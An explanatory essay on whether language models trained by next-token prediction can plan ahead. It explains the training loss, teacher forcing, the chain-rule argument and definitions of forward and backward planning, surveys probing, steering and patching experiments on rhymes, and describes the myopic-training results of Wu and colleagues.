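# Does next-token prediction rule out planning in language models?

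## How language models are trained and what counts as planning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. (A token is the unit of text the model works with, roughly a word or part of one.) Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until the reply ends. Many people conclude that because the model only produces the next token, it cannot have a plan for the whole reply, and any coherence in the reply must come from a long run of good local guesses.

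According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the conventional wisdom "in at least some quarters" is that language models are sophisticated autocomplete. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe a small but growing belief among researchers that these models are merely impressive improv artists. People imagine plans, revise them and backtrack before they act, but the basic design of a language model has no explicit component for this. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, holds, however, that a model trained to predict one word at a time may compute much further ahead.

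Producing one token at a time doesn't show that a language model has no plan, because the training objective, the output procedure and the computation inside the model are different things. The training objective is the score that developers adjust the model to improve. The output procedure is the loop of picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again. The computation is what the network does with the text to produce its probabilities for the next token. A fact about one of these doesn't settle the others. Someone typing a message also produces one character at a time, but may already have planned what to say.

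Arithmetic illustrates the difference between what a model is trained to predict and what it computes. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) uses a sum whose answer is 578. If 578 is a single token, the network has to determine all three digits before it outputs anything. If the digits are separate tokens, the training penalty at the first position depends only on the 5. The paper's hypothesis is that models compute what they need to reduce the penalty and are under no direct pressure to compute more. This is explicitly a claim about what training rewards, and it leaves open what a model can represent. Even on this strict reading of the objective, researchers would still have to examine the model's internals to find out whether it already represents the 7 and the 8 when it outputs the 5.

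### One step of generation and one step of training

The standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates next-token prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". These five words are the context, meaning all the tokens before the one to predict. The network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. With a toy vocabulary of four words, the scores might be 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing each result by their sum, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

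The software then draws a token at random with those odds. Say it draws "all". The context is now "So long and thanks for all", the model runs again, and this time "the" comes out on top with 0.77. That is all there is to the output procedure, apart from some adjustments that make unlikely tokens rarer still. The random draw matters for planning, though. The network supplied the odds, but a roll of the dice chose "all" over "the", so any plan for the later words has to survive choices that the network did not make. (Experimenters can avoid the dice by always taking the most probable token, which makes a model's output repeatable.)

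Training uses the same probabilities and no dice. The developers take an existing text, here "So long and thanks for all", and have the model make a prediction at every position: after "So", after "So long", and so on up to "for". At each position the text itself supplies the right answer. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. For "all" at 0.44 the loss is about 0.82. At 0.9 it would have been about 0.11, and at 0.01 about 4.6, so confident mistakes cost a lot. Averaged over a text, the quantity is

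loss = average over positions t of −log p(token t+1 | tokens 1 to t)

An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts all the network's weights to lower this average. As a training method, next-token prediction means repeating this process over vast amounts of text.

During training, a language model predicts each token from the correct text so far, never from its own output. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose the training text begins "So long and thanks", but after "So long and" the model gives most of its probability to "goodbye". The mistake increases the loss, and the next prediction still starts from "So long and thanks". During generation, if the software samples "goodbye", every later prediction has "goodbye" in its context. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026), which traces teacher forcing to Williams and Zipser in 1989, makes the same distinction between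 training, where the model is tested on correct prefixes, and use, where it has to continue prefixes it generated itself.

Bachmann and Nagarajan think much of the debate about planning confuses these two phases. A common objection is that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains at least one mistake about 87% of the time. This is a real weakness in carrying out a plan during generation, but the model may still have learned a good plan, and a wrapper that checks its output and backtracks could correct the mistakes. Their own concern is that teacher forcing might prevent the model from learning the plan at all, which no wrapper could fix.

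### What the network keeps from earlier tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes this type of network as a set of columns, one for each token position. Each column passes through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. At every layer, the network computes a list of numbers for that position, called its hidden state. The hidden state starts as a plain code for the token, and each layer adds to it. The network then converts the final hidden state into scores for each possible next token.

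The columns also use information from earlier positions, through a mechanism called attention. Attention builds the new hidden state at a position partly from a weighted sum of hidden states in the layer below, at that position and at earlier ones. The weights depend on how relevant each earlier position is to the current one. The textbook's example is "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". If the next words are "was too tired", "it" is the chicken, and if they are "was too wide", "it" is the road. The text up to "it" doesn't settle which noun is meant. The hidden state there draws heavily on both nouns and might carry information about each. A hidden state can therefore hold information relevant to several possible continuations.

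In these models, each position in a text can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so adding a token to the end leaves the hidden states at all earlier positions unchanged. Whatever the network computed at "thanks" stays available, through attention, when it gets to "for" and "all". The popular picture of a model that starts afresh at every word, with only the text to go on, is therefore misleading. The hidden state at "thanks" can help predict both the next token and every token after that. This makes planning mechanically possible, but experiments are needed to determine whether training produces it.

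### Base models and chat models

The training described so far is the first stage, called pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. Jurafsky and Martin list two further stages. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, they show it pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better, and train it to produce the better one, often by reinforcement learning. Post-training covers everything after pretraining and produces a chat model.

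Instruction tuning changes the training texts but keeps the same loss, the negative log-probability of the correct next token. Reinforcement learning changes the training method more. In the kind that McGoldrick (2026) describes in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, the model writes its own attempts at a task, a program scores the outcomes, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable. The model still generates one token at a time, but it learns from its own successful attempts instead of existing text. McGoldrick concludes that "next-token predictor" is a fair description of a base model's behaviour but an incomplete description of a chat model's.

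If that is right, base models test the question most directly. Finding a plan inside a chat model would refute the claim that systems which output one token at a time cannot plan, but it would not show that next-token prediction produced the plan, because reinforcement learning might have. Experimenters differ in how far they address this problem. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested both the base and chat versions of every model they studied, except for one whose base version was not public. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, ran their main experiments on chat models and reported the base-model results in an appendix.

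### Senses of "plan"

In the weakest sense of the word, a model plans if its later output can be predicted from its hidden states. For example, a researcher might use the hidden state at one point in a text to predict a word that the model outputs ten tokens later. Some researchers have treated this as planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply with the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. It would probably be easy to predict the 10 from the hidden state at 4, but the model needs no representation of 10 to write 6, since it only has to add two to the last number. A model that always outputs the same token is even more predictable, yet it plans even less. Output may be predictable because the text is regular, without any preparation inside the model.

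Hanna and Ameisen therefore define forward planning causally. The model must represent a later token or idea, and that representation must cause the model to produce it somewhere beyond the next position. The counting model does not meet this definition unless a representation of 10 is already having an effect when the model writes 4.

Even so, a model can plan forward and still improvise many of the words on the way to its goal. For example, a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The network may well have a representation of Austin by the time it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may well stop "Austin" from appearing two tokens later. That would count as forward planning. But the representation probably didn't affect the word "is", which anyone could predict without knowing the capital of Texas. Hanna and Ameisen reserve the term backward planning for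 cases where the representation of the goal also shapes the words that lead up to it. One of their test sentences is "Someone who handles financial records is", which continues naturally with "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows, so a representation of "accountant" can influence the article one word before the noun appears. They count a case as planning only if it meets both the forward and backward conditions.

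Researchers favour rhyme as a test case because a model could choose the rhyming word well before writing it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives the opening line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a possible second line, "and hoped that dawn would end the night." A model could have chosen "night" at the line break and built the second line to end on it. Or it could have chosen each word as it went, and only looked for a rhyme for "fright" when it reached the last word. Both processes could produce the same couplet, so reading the poem can't show which one the model used.

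Researchers define these terms differently. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating a representation that encodes a later token, and require causation only for successful planning. Backward planning, for example, succeeds if the words in between make the goal word more likely. Hanna and Ameisen include the causal requirement in their definition of planning itself. The stricter definition seems better, since the counting model would qualify as planning under the looser one. Because the definitions differ, two papers can also both report "forward planning" and have shown different things.

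A model can also write its plan down, as an outline before an essay or pages of reasoning before an answer. This text then becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Maar and colleagues call this explicit planning, as opposed to implicit planning in the hidden states. The dispute is over what happens when a model writes no outline, since hardly anyone doubts that models can write them.

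In the most demanding sense, planning is search: the planner comes up with several alternatives, compares them, and drops the ones that lead nowhere. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe people planning this way, and many sceptics probably have this sense in mind. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the computation's horizon, which is how far ahead it reaches, from branch awareness, which is whether the model keeps track of possible continuations other than the one it eventually writes. Branch awareness would still fall short of search, because a model could retain two options without comparing them.

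One well-known argument against planning is also strongest when applied to search. Maar and colleagues quote Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue that a system that spends a constant amount of time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning by itself. A fixed stack of layers does limit how much a model can compare long chains of alternatives before producing a token, but the model can still easily keep one rhyme word available over the length of a line. Maar and colleagues reply in roughly this way, and add that people aren't very good planners in general either but still plan ahead when they speak.

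### Probes, steering and patching

To tell these senses apart, experimenters measure hidden states and interfere with them. They measure with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read some property of the text from a hidden state. Ma and Rui use one of the simplest kinds, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds a constant, and applies softmax to get a probability for each token. They let a model complete 1,000 couplets, record its hidden state at each line break, and train the probe to predict the rhyme word that the model went on to write. They then test the probe on another 200 couplets. A good score shows that the hidden state at the line break contains easily readable information about the rhyme, but not that the model uses it. Attention may have copied the sound of "fright" into the line break without any later computation using it. A probe can also pick up quirks of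 its training data, and a very flexible one can memorise its answers, so experimenters need to compare its score with results at other positions and on ordinary prose. A poor score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complex form.

Steering changes the hidden state and watches what happens to the output. To move a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", Maar and colleagues run it on 85 first lines of each sort and record the hidden state at one chosen position, either the last word or the line break. They average each group and compute

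steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

They then add this vector to the hidden state at only that position in a new line ending in "sick", and let the model continue as usual. If the second line now ends in "rain", something at that position can control a word several tokens later, which a probe could not have shown. But the added vector may push the hidden state further than any natural text would. They used the factor of 1.5 because slightly larger pushes gave more consistent effects, and they kept whichever layer and position worked best. Also, a vector added at the word "sick" may only change which word the rest of the network treats as the end of the line. The next line would then rhyme with "pain" even if the model improvised everything up to its final word, so evidence for backward planning has to come from the words between "sick" and that final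 word.

Hanna and Ameisen steer with features. A feature is a direction in the hidden states that represents one recognisable thing, such as a word or a rhyme sound. They find features with transcoders, auxiliary networks that each imitate one component of the model while keeping most features at zero on any given input. A researcher reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "accountant". The researcher then sets the feature to zero (ablation) or multiplies it, and checks whether "an" becomes less or more likely. Ablation has an advantage over adding a vector because it tests something that was already active in the model. Its weakness is that the label is a person's interpretation and may oversimplify what the feature represents.

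In activation patching, the experimenter replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with a hidden state from another run. Ma and Rui run the model on a line that ends in "fright" and on one with a different rhyme, copy the hidden state at one layer and position from the second run into the first, and count how often the next line takes the second run's rhyme. They call a position where this works a causally active planning site. They use a weaker term, planning-compatible representation, for a position where a probe only predicts the coming rhyme unusually well. Patching needs no training data, and the copied state is one that the model actually computes. But patching copies the whole state at once, so the result does not show whether the state encoded a particular word or just a sound. If a patch has no effect, the line break may contain no rhyme information that matters, or it may contain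 some that later positions don't need because they can still attend to "fright" itself. Counting final rhymes also tests only forward planning, since a patched model that found the new rhyme without preparing for it would score as well as one that built the line around it.

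## The argument that predicting text from long contexts teaches structure

Someone who typed "tell me a story" into ChatGPT in early 2023 usually got a fairy tale in five parts. A hero lives somewhere peaceful, trouble arrives (often a dragon), the hero makes a plan, there is a battle, and everyone celebrates. Some users saw a global plan in this. They thought the model was already heading toward the celebration when it wrote "Once upon a time", and that this influenced its choice of words.

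Sceptics can reasonably reply that a model could produce this arc without planning it. If a person writes the first half of such a story and asks ChatGPT to finish it, the usual battle and celebration will probably follow, and the model can't have planned the half it didn't write. Stories tend to go this way, so if a dragon has turned up and nobody has fought it, a fight is a good guess. A model could write the whole story by guessing like this at every point, without the celebration having any influence on the opening. ChatGPT has also had post-training, which may be why its stories are so similar. Anyone who thinks next-token prediction produces planning needs a reason to expect it from the training itself.

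Newgas (2026), in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, makes this argument with an analogy. A spy is driving in a foreign country and must not stand out. The simplest precaution is to make each manoeuvre as often as the locals do, which means very few U-turns. A more careful spy notices that cars rarely turn left twice in a row and enter a cul-de-sac only at the start or end of a journey. But most cars are going somewhere, so a convincing spy needs a map and turns that fit a route. Each turn corresponds to a token, and although the spy can only make one turn at a time, he does best by thinking about whole journeys. Newgas concludes that the phrase "next-token prediction" wrongly suggests that a model does none of the computation for a token until it is about to produce it.

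The analogy fits generation better than training. During training, a language model is more like a taxi passenger who bets on each turn before the driver makes it but never chooses the route. A passenger who works out that the driver is heading for the airport will win more bets than one who knows only how often taxis turn left. Whether a language model learns anything like a plan this way depends on which predictions training rewards.

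### Token losses add up to a loss on the whole text

Predicting the next token sounds like a short-sighted goal, but the chain rule of probability connects it to whole texts. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

p(x1, x2, …, xT) = p(x1) × p(x2 | x1) × … × p(xT | x1, …, xT−1)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

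−log p(whole text) = sum over all positions of −log p(token | tokens before it)

The terms on the right are the losses on the single tokens. In the textbook example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and "the" then had a probability of 0.77. The two losses are 0.82 and 0.26, which add up to 1.08. The probability of getting both words is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and −log 0.34 is also 1.08. So for any given text, lowering the average loss per token is the same as raising the probability of the entire text. Likewise, if a model's probabilities are right at every step, drawing one token at a time produces whole texts in the right proportions.

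Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that, for responses up to some maximum length, every probability distribution over complete responses corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities, and vice versa. So even if a poet always picks the rhyme first and builds the line backwards from it, some set of next-token probabilities would reproduce that poet's output perfectly. This refutes the strongest form of the sceptical claim, that a system which only predicts the next token can't produce what a planner produces.

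This result is weaker than it may seem, because it concerns which probabilities are right, and a large enough lookup table could contain them without any planning.

### Later words affect the best guess about earlier ones

Take the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", and suppose that it continues with "an accountant" 60% of the time, "an auditor" 15% and "a bookkeeper" 25%. (These numbers are invented.) The next token is then "an" with probability 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. Suppose one model ignores the coming noun and always gives "an" its overall frequency relative to "a", say 0.2. Its expected loss on the article is

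0.75 × (−log 0.2) + 0.25 × (−log 0.8) = 1.26 nats

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones. A model that gives "an" its correct probability has an expected loss of

0.75 × (−log 0.75) + 0.25 × (−log 0.25) = 0.56 nats

No model can do better than 0.56, because the context doesn't settle which job the sentence is about. The 0.70-nat difference means the better model gives the correct article about twice as much probability, on a geometric average. This improvement is in the loss for the next token, so training on that loss alone would reward a model for taking later words into account.

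Blondel and colleagues show how general this is. They start with a function that scores complete responses. Say it scores "an accountant" at log 12, "an auditor" at log 3 and "a bookkeeper" at log 5. Applying softmax to these scores gives 60%, 15% and 25% again. To match these probabilities one token at a time, a model can score each token as

score(token) = immediate score + log of the sum of exp(score) over the tokens that could follow it

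with the second term missing for the token that ends the response. Here the immediate score of the article is zero, because the function only gives credit once the noun is there. So "an" gets log(12 + 3) = log 15 and "a" gets log 5, and softmax turns these into 0.75 and 0.25. In reinforcement learning this formula is known as the soft Bellman equation. It works back from the value of final outcomes to the value of earlier moves, so a perfect next-token predictor outputs the same numbers as a planner that looked ahead through every possible continuation.

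A real model can't do that calculation by brute force, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. A transformer must approximate the sum in a fixed number of layers, and its approximation may be crude.

The need to look ahead comes from the order of prediction. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, point out that left to right is only one way to split up the probability of a text. A model could also predict the noun first, giving "accountant" a probability of 0.60 and then "an" a probability of 1. Going left to right, it would give "an" 0.75 and then "accountant" 0.80. Both orders give the phrase a probability of 0.60, but only the left-to-right model has to account for the noun before it appears. People often work in the easier order because, as *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) observes, they usually know what they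 want to say before they know how they will phrase it.

In extreme cases, predicting text is much harder than writing it. Imagine a web page on which every line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model that reads "8633" has to factor it to predict "89". If the primes were hundreds of digits long, multiplying them would still be easy, but factoring their product would take an enormous amount of computation. Some proponents conclude that the skill needed to predict human text can exceed human skill.

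That is right about the task, but the difficulty of a task is little evidence of what a model learns from it. If the opponent's move in rock-paper-scissors is visible in advance but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the cipher. A player who wins a third of the games hasn't broken it, and the difficulty of perfect play is no evidence of that player's skill. Similarly, a language model can have a reasonably low loss while getting every line of the prime-number page wrong.

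A model can also get "an" right without representing "accountant". If phrases like "handles financial records is" are common enough in the training texts, the model can store how often "an" follows them. The argument for planning is stronger for descriptions the model hasn't seen. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations and 100 ways to describe each. A table that links descriptions directly to articles needs 100,000 entries. But the model has to work out the noun anyway, since it must predict it one token later, and once it has the noun, it only needs to know which of 1,000 nouns take "an". Going through the noun therefore probably requires less storage. But this is a guess about what gradient descent finds, and checking it takes an experiment like Hanna and Ameisen's ablations.

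### Work at one position can help later positions

The lookahead described so far serves only to improve the model's next guess, but training can also favor computation that doesn't help that guess at all. Later positions can read a hidden state through attention, so gradient descent adjusts the computation that produces it partly to reduce the losses at those positions.

janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, gives the example of a text that begins "The Eiffel Tower". The next token is almost certainly "is", and a model can predict that without any facts about the tower. Yet in the experiments that janus cites, models retrieve such facts, including where the tower is, as soon as the name appears. A later position can then use them if the text asks for the city. For predicting "is", retrieving the location would be wasted effort.

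The two uses can compete. In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld describes a toy model with a shared part that produces a summary of the input. One predictor uses the summary to guess a first answer, and another uses the summary and the correct first answer to guess a second. Training adjusts the shared part to reduce both losses. If the summary can hold only a little information, what it should include depends on both answers. When the first answer is easy, most of the space should go to information that helps predict the second. A transformer with limited capacity may likewise make a slightly worse prediction at one position so that it can make better ones later.

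Newgas goes further and thinks training will probably favour a structure that helps with many future tokens over one that only helps with the next. This is sometimes true. For example, a structure that lowers the loss by 0.01 nats on each of the next 500 tokens lowers it by 5 nats in total, which is better than lowering it by 1 nat on the next token alone. But the model can also do the work at later positions. In the "fright" and "night" couplet, it could find the rhyme at the last word. Preparing "night" at the line break lowers the loss only if the words in between depend on the rhyme, or if finding a good rhyme takes more layers than the model has at the last position. Preparation also helps if many later positions need the same result. So training can reward early work, but it may not reward a given plan.

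All of this concerns pretraining. If the argument is right, base models should already show signs of looking ahead, before any chat training.

### A range of continuations instead of one chosen plan

In the accountant example, the best predictor gives the three jobs probabilities of 60%, 15% and 25%, without ever selecting "accountant". The random draw determines much of the choice between them. If it produces "an", "bookkeeper" drops out and the other two rise to 80% and 20%. If it produces "a", only "bookkeeper" is left.

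A user might ask a chat model to think of a number from 1 to 100, reply only "Ready", and then answer yes-or-no questions about the number. To test whether the model has picked a number when it writes "Ready", an experimenter could copy its state at that moment and continue from it several times with different questions. A person who had picked 37 would end at 37 every time. A language model might well end at different numbers, depending on the questions and the random draws. In that case, the model had not picked a number when it wrote "Ready", and each answer narrowed the set of candidates.

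Next-token training favours not settling on a number in advance. In a transcript of two people playing a number-guessing game, suppose the first question is whether the number is above 50. The earlier text gives no hint of the number, so the answer is "yes" about half the time. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69 nats. A model that had settled on 37 and gave "no" a probability of 0.99 would have an expected loss of 2.31 nats. It would be confidently wrong half the time, because its 37 is unrelated to the number picked by the person in the transcript.

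In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) extend this idea to a chatbot's whole personality, which they suggest viewing as a superposition of many possible characters. In *"Yes, and" mode. Understanding language models as improv*, Stafford uses the game of twenty questions to argue that a model's apparent intentions exist only in its performance. The game supports Stafford on hidden choices, but it is weaker support for the general claim because its rules keep the answer out of the text. Ordinary text contains many clues about how it will continue, and a model that narrows a sentence's possible endings to two good ones has useful information to act on.

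Newgas accepts this limitation. The spy's best strategy would be to pick a distant city at random and drive there. A language model that doesn't write out its reasoning first can't make that random choice, because its hidden states are determined by the text and randomness enters only when the software draws a token. But once the first few turns have made some destinations more likely than others, the model can use that information.

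Noci and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that next-token prediction forces a model to commit to a single choice at every step, so it can't explore several plausible continuations. This fairly describes the output procedure, because the software picks one token and never revises it. But the training loss is computed from the model's probabilities, and it penalizes a model for committing too early. It is harder to answer their other complaint, that every token gets the same amount of computation even though a hard choice can need more than an easy one.

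A model that represents several possible continuations can still meet the causal definition of planning. If a representation that gives "accountant" a 60% probability makes "an" more likely, then a possible later word is influencing an earlier one, even though other words are still possible. In a base model, planning would probably look like a weighted set of goals that shrinks as the text continues. A single firm goal should appear only where the preceding text leaves one good option.

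### Rebuilding the plan at every token

A human author has thoughts that aren't on the page, but a language model that writes no notes has only the text. It therefore has to form any plan again after each new token, first at "Once upon a" and then at "Once upon a time". If it had sampled "horse" instead of "time", the plan would have been quite different. Some sceptics think this is too unlike a human plan to be called one. They compare the model to a Go program that plays just as well from the middle of a game it never played. Such a program seems to carry no plan from move to move, and it may be more accurate to call it very good at choosing the next move.

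For a transformer, the difference between rebuilding a plan and keeping one is smaller than it sounds, because the hidden states at earlier positions don't change as the text grows. The software usually stores these states to save time, but recomputing them would give the same output. The computation at the newest position can depart from an earlier plan, but people also revise their plans when something unexpected happens.

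The objection does apply to plans that the text doesn't determine, such as a secretly chosen number. Rhymes are different because the first line of a couplet narrows the options. A typist who forgot everything after each word, and had to reread the page before typing the next, could still work out each time how the line should end and choose a word that leads there. This would be inefficient, but each choice would depend on a word that comes later in the line.

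### The training text is fixed

A model's predictions don't change its training text, so it can't lower its loss by overestimating the probability of continuations that are easier to predict. Suppose that half of all letters with a certain opening continue with stock phrases, which add 5 nats to the loss in total, and the other half with a personal story, which adds 50. If the model raises the probability of the stock phrases from 0.5 to 0.9 at the point where the letters diverge, its expected loss there rises from 0.69 to 1.20 nats. Its later losses still average 27.5 nats, because half the letters in the training data still contain personal stories. janus calls this property of the training consequence-blindness.

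Training also doesn't reward a model for leaving hints for later predictions in its output. In Oesterheld's example, the toy model gets the input 10 and has to predict the 10th Fibonacci number, 55, and then the 11th, 89. The first predictor can compute Fibonacci numbers and the second can't. If the first wrote 55.0000000000034, the second could add the 34 in the decimals to 55 and get 89. Training won't produce this trick because it always gives the second predictor the correct 55, without the decimals, and the decimals make the first prediction worse.

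In a dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, habryka and dxu argue about how much this matters. habryka calls language models "1-token reasoners". A person working on a long problem learns to restate it from time to time to keep track of it. A pretrained model restates a problem only as often as the writers in its training data did, even if restating it more often would greatly improve its later output. It gets no feedback on how its tokens affect what it writes afterwards. habryka also thinks that text is a poor record of thought. A writer may have paused for an hour or looked something up between two words, but the text shows only the next word.

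dxu replies that habryka's argument ignores what the training text is like. If the writer was pursuing a goal, then the correct next token is one that serves the goal, and a good predictor has to take the goal into account. The comparison is with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and similar games. Its network outputs probabilities for the immediate next move only, but it learned them by imitating a search through 800 positions. dxu would expect the network to look past the next move internally, even though nothing in its stated objective mentions later moves. habryka's answer is that all this would have to happen within a single pass through the network.

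One reader of the dialogue argued from the chain rule that the model isn't greedy, since drawing each token from the right probabilities is equivalent to drawing whole texts from the right probabilities. habryka replied that this misses the point, because nothing in pretraining encourages a model to write an improbable token because it will help later, such as an intermediate step in an addition too long to do in one pass.

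I think both are right, but about different things that people call planning. Pretraining rewards a model for anticipating where a text is going, but not for steering it somewhere convenient. Backward planning needs only anticipation. When a person writes "and hoped that dawn would end the night", the early words fit the rhyme because the person had it in mind. A model that predicts such lines well will make the same early words likely, so it will tend to write them when it generates text.

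Predictions and training text are no longer completely separate. Web text now includes the output of earlier models, and janus notes that nobody knows how this affects what later models learn. Reinforcement learning removes the separation entirely, since it trains a model on its own attempts.

### How much a plan is worth to the loss

Newgas imagines a detective story that ends with the murderer's name. A model can predict the name if it has followed the clues, but otherwise must guess. Guessing among four equally likely suspects gives a loss of log 4, or 1.39 nats, while knowing the answer reduces the loss to zero. But if the novel has 100,000 tokens with an average loss of 2 nats each, the total loss is 200,000 nats, and solving the murder reduces it by about seven millionths.

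The culprit's identity also affects smaller things earlier in the book, such as who avoids a question, so the real gain is probably somewhat larger. It's still tiny compared with the gain from ordinary grammar. If the novel contains 100 places where looking ahead to a noun lowers the loss on "a" or "an" by 0.70 nats, the total is 70 nats, about fifty times the gain from naming the murderer. If a model learns plans roughly in proportion to how much they lower the loss, it should learn short, common ones first. It may learn plans that span a chapter much later, or never. A small gain can still matter over a very large amount of text, especially if one skill helps with many kinds of document, but the chain rule doesn't guarantee that a model will learn that skill.

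A model may not learn structure even when doing so would greatly improve its predictions. The chain rule identifies the best possible predictor, but gradient descent may not find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan raise this concern about teacher forcing.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* answers the sceptics by arguing that a language model's training objective doesn't describe the computation that training produced. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about reproduction. Many neuroscientists also think that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, which doesn't mean that people can't think. Alexander's example from language models is how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a next-token task. Anthropic's researchers found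 that the model tracks its position in the line using spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares positions by rotating them, a method that would be hard to guess from the training objective.

This is a good answer to people who say that a next-token predictor can't plan because it only predicts the next token. It is equally a problem for people who say that models must plan because planning would lower the loss. Training may have produced a simpler way to get most of the same benefit, such as storing phrases or searching for the rhyme at the last word.

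## Tests of whether training prepares a model for later tokens

Earlier probing work had shown that a hidden state often contains information about tokens further on. To find out why, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, removed any reward that training gives a model for preparing for later tokens and looked at what got worse.

"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" compares two explanations for why a model's computation at one position helps it predict later tokens. According to the pre-caching hypothesis, the model does some computation only because it will help later, such as looking up the Eiffel Tower's location when the next token is almost certainly "is". According to the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the results happen to be useful at later positions too. For example,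 recognising that a text is a recipe helps predict the next word and still helps fifty words later.

### How a later loss changes earlier work

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, which makes it hard to see whose work gradient descent is improving when it lowers a given loss. Wu and colleagues therefore imagine that each position has its own copy of the weights: θ1 at position 1, θ2 at position 2, and so on. Let ℓj be the loss on the prediction made at position j. Attention only reaches backward, so ℓ1 depends on θ1 alone, ℓ2 depends on θ1 and θ2, and ℓ3 depends on all of the first three copies. The derivative dℓ2/dθ1, for example, measures how the loss at position 2 would change with a small change to the weights at position 1. In a text with three positions, the derivatives that can differ from zero are

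| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at position 1 | dℓ1/dθ1 | dℓ2/dθ1 | dℓ3/dθ1 |
| Work at position 2 | | dℓ2/dθ2 | dℓ3/dθ2 |
| Work at position 3 | | | dℓ3/dθ3 |

In reality the copies are a single set of weights θ, so changing θ changes all of them at once. The chain rule of calculus (a different rule from the one for probabilities) adds up the effects. For a text with n positions and total loss L,

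dL/dθ = sum over i from 1 to n of (sum over j from i to n of dℓj/dθi)

The table's diagonal terms, where i = j, adjust the computation at a position to improve that position's own prediction. The off-diagonal terms, where j is greater than i, adjust it to improve a later prediction. If a text about the Eiffel Tower mentions Paris ten tokens after the name, the loss on "Paris" contributes a term that can strengthen the lookup at "Tower".

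Wu and colleagues measured the diagonal and off-diagonal parts at published checkpoints of Pythia-410M, a base model with 410 million weights. The diagonal part was larger throughout training, even though a 64-token sequence has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones.

### Training with the off-diagonal terms removed

Wu and colleagues call their altered method myopic training. The model still attends to earlier positions, but the gradient calculation treats the hidden states there as fixed numbers. The loss at each position can therefore improve how the model uses those hidden states, but not how it computes them. A myopic model can still use breadcrumbs, meaning information that earlier positions computed for their own predictions, but training doesn't reward it for computing information to help later positions.

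The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary model. If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap should be small. Nobody can find the best model of either kind, so the experimenters train one of each and compare their losses. They also prove that myopic training reaches a properly myopic solution, but the proof assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum, and the loss of a real network doesn't have this shape.

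They first built a task in which preparation should pay. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the right answer is x_n. If it is on, the right answer is

sin(10 × x_(n−1)) + sin(10 × x_(n−2)) + … + sin(10 × x_(n−10))

The sum at position n covers only earlier numbers, so the sine of 10 × x_n doesn't help the model at that position. A model with two layers can still compute each sine in its first layer when the number arrives, then add ten stored sines in its second. Without that preparation, it must compute ten sines from raw numbers in a single layer.

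The answers here are numbers, so the loss measures how far off they are. Divided by p to make them comparable, the losses were

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Always answering zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned very little of the sum, and at p = 1 they learned nothing useful. The ordinary model learned to compute the sines even at p = 0.01, when the switch is on only 1% of the time and there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine. Linear probes, which could not have computed the sines themselves, supported this reading. After the first layer, the hidden state at each position contained the sine of its own number but none of the earlier sines, which appeared after the second layer.

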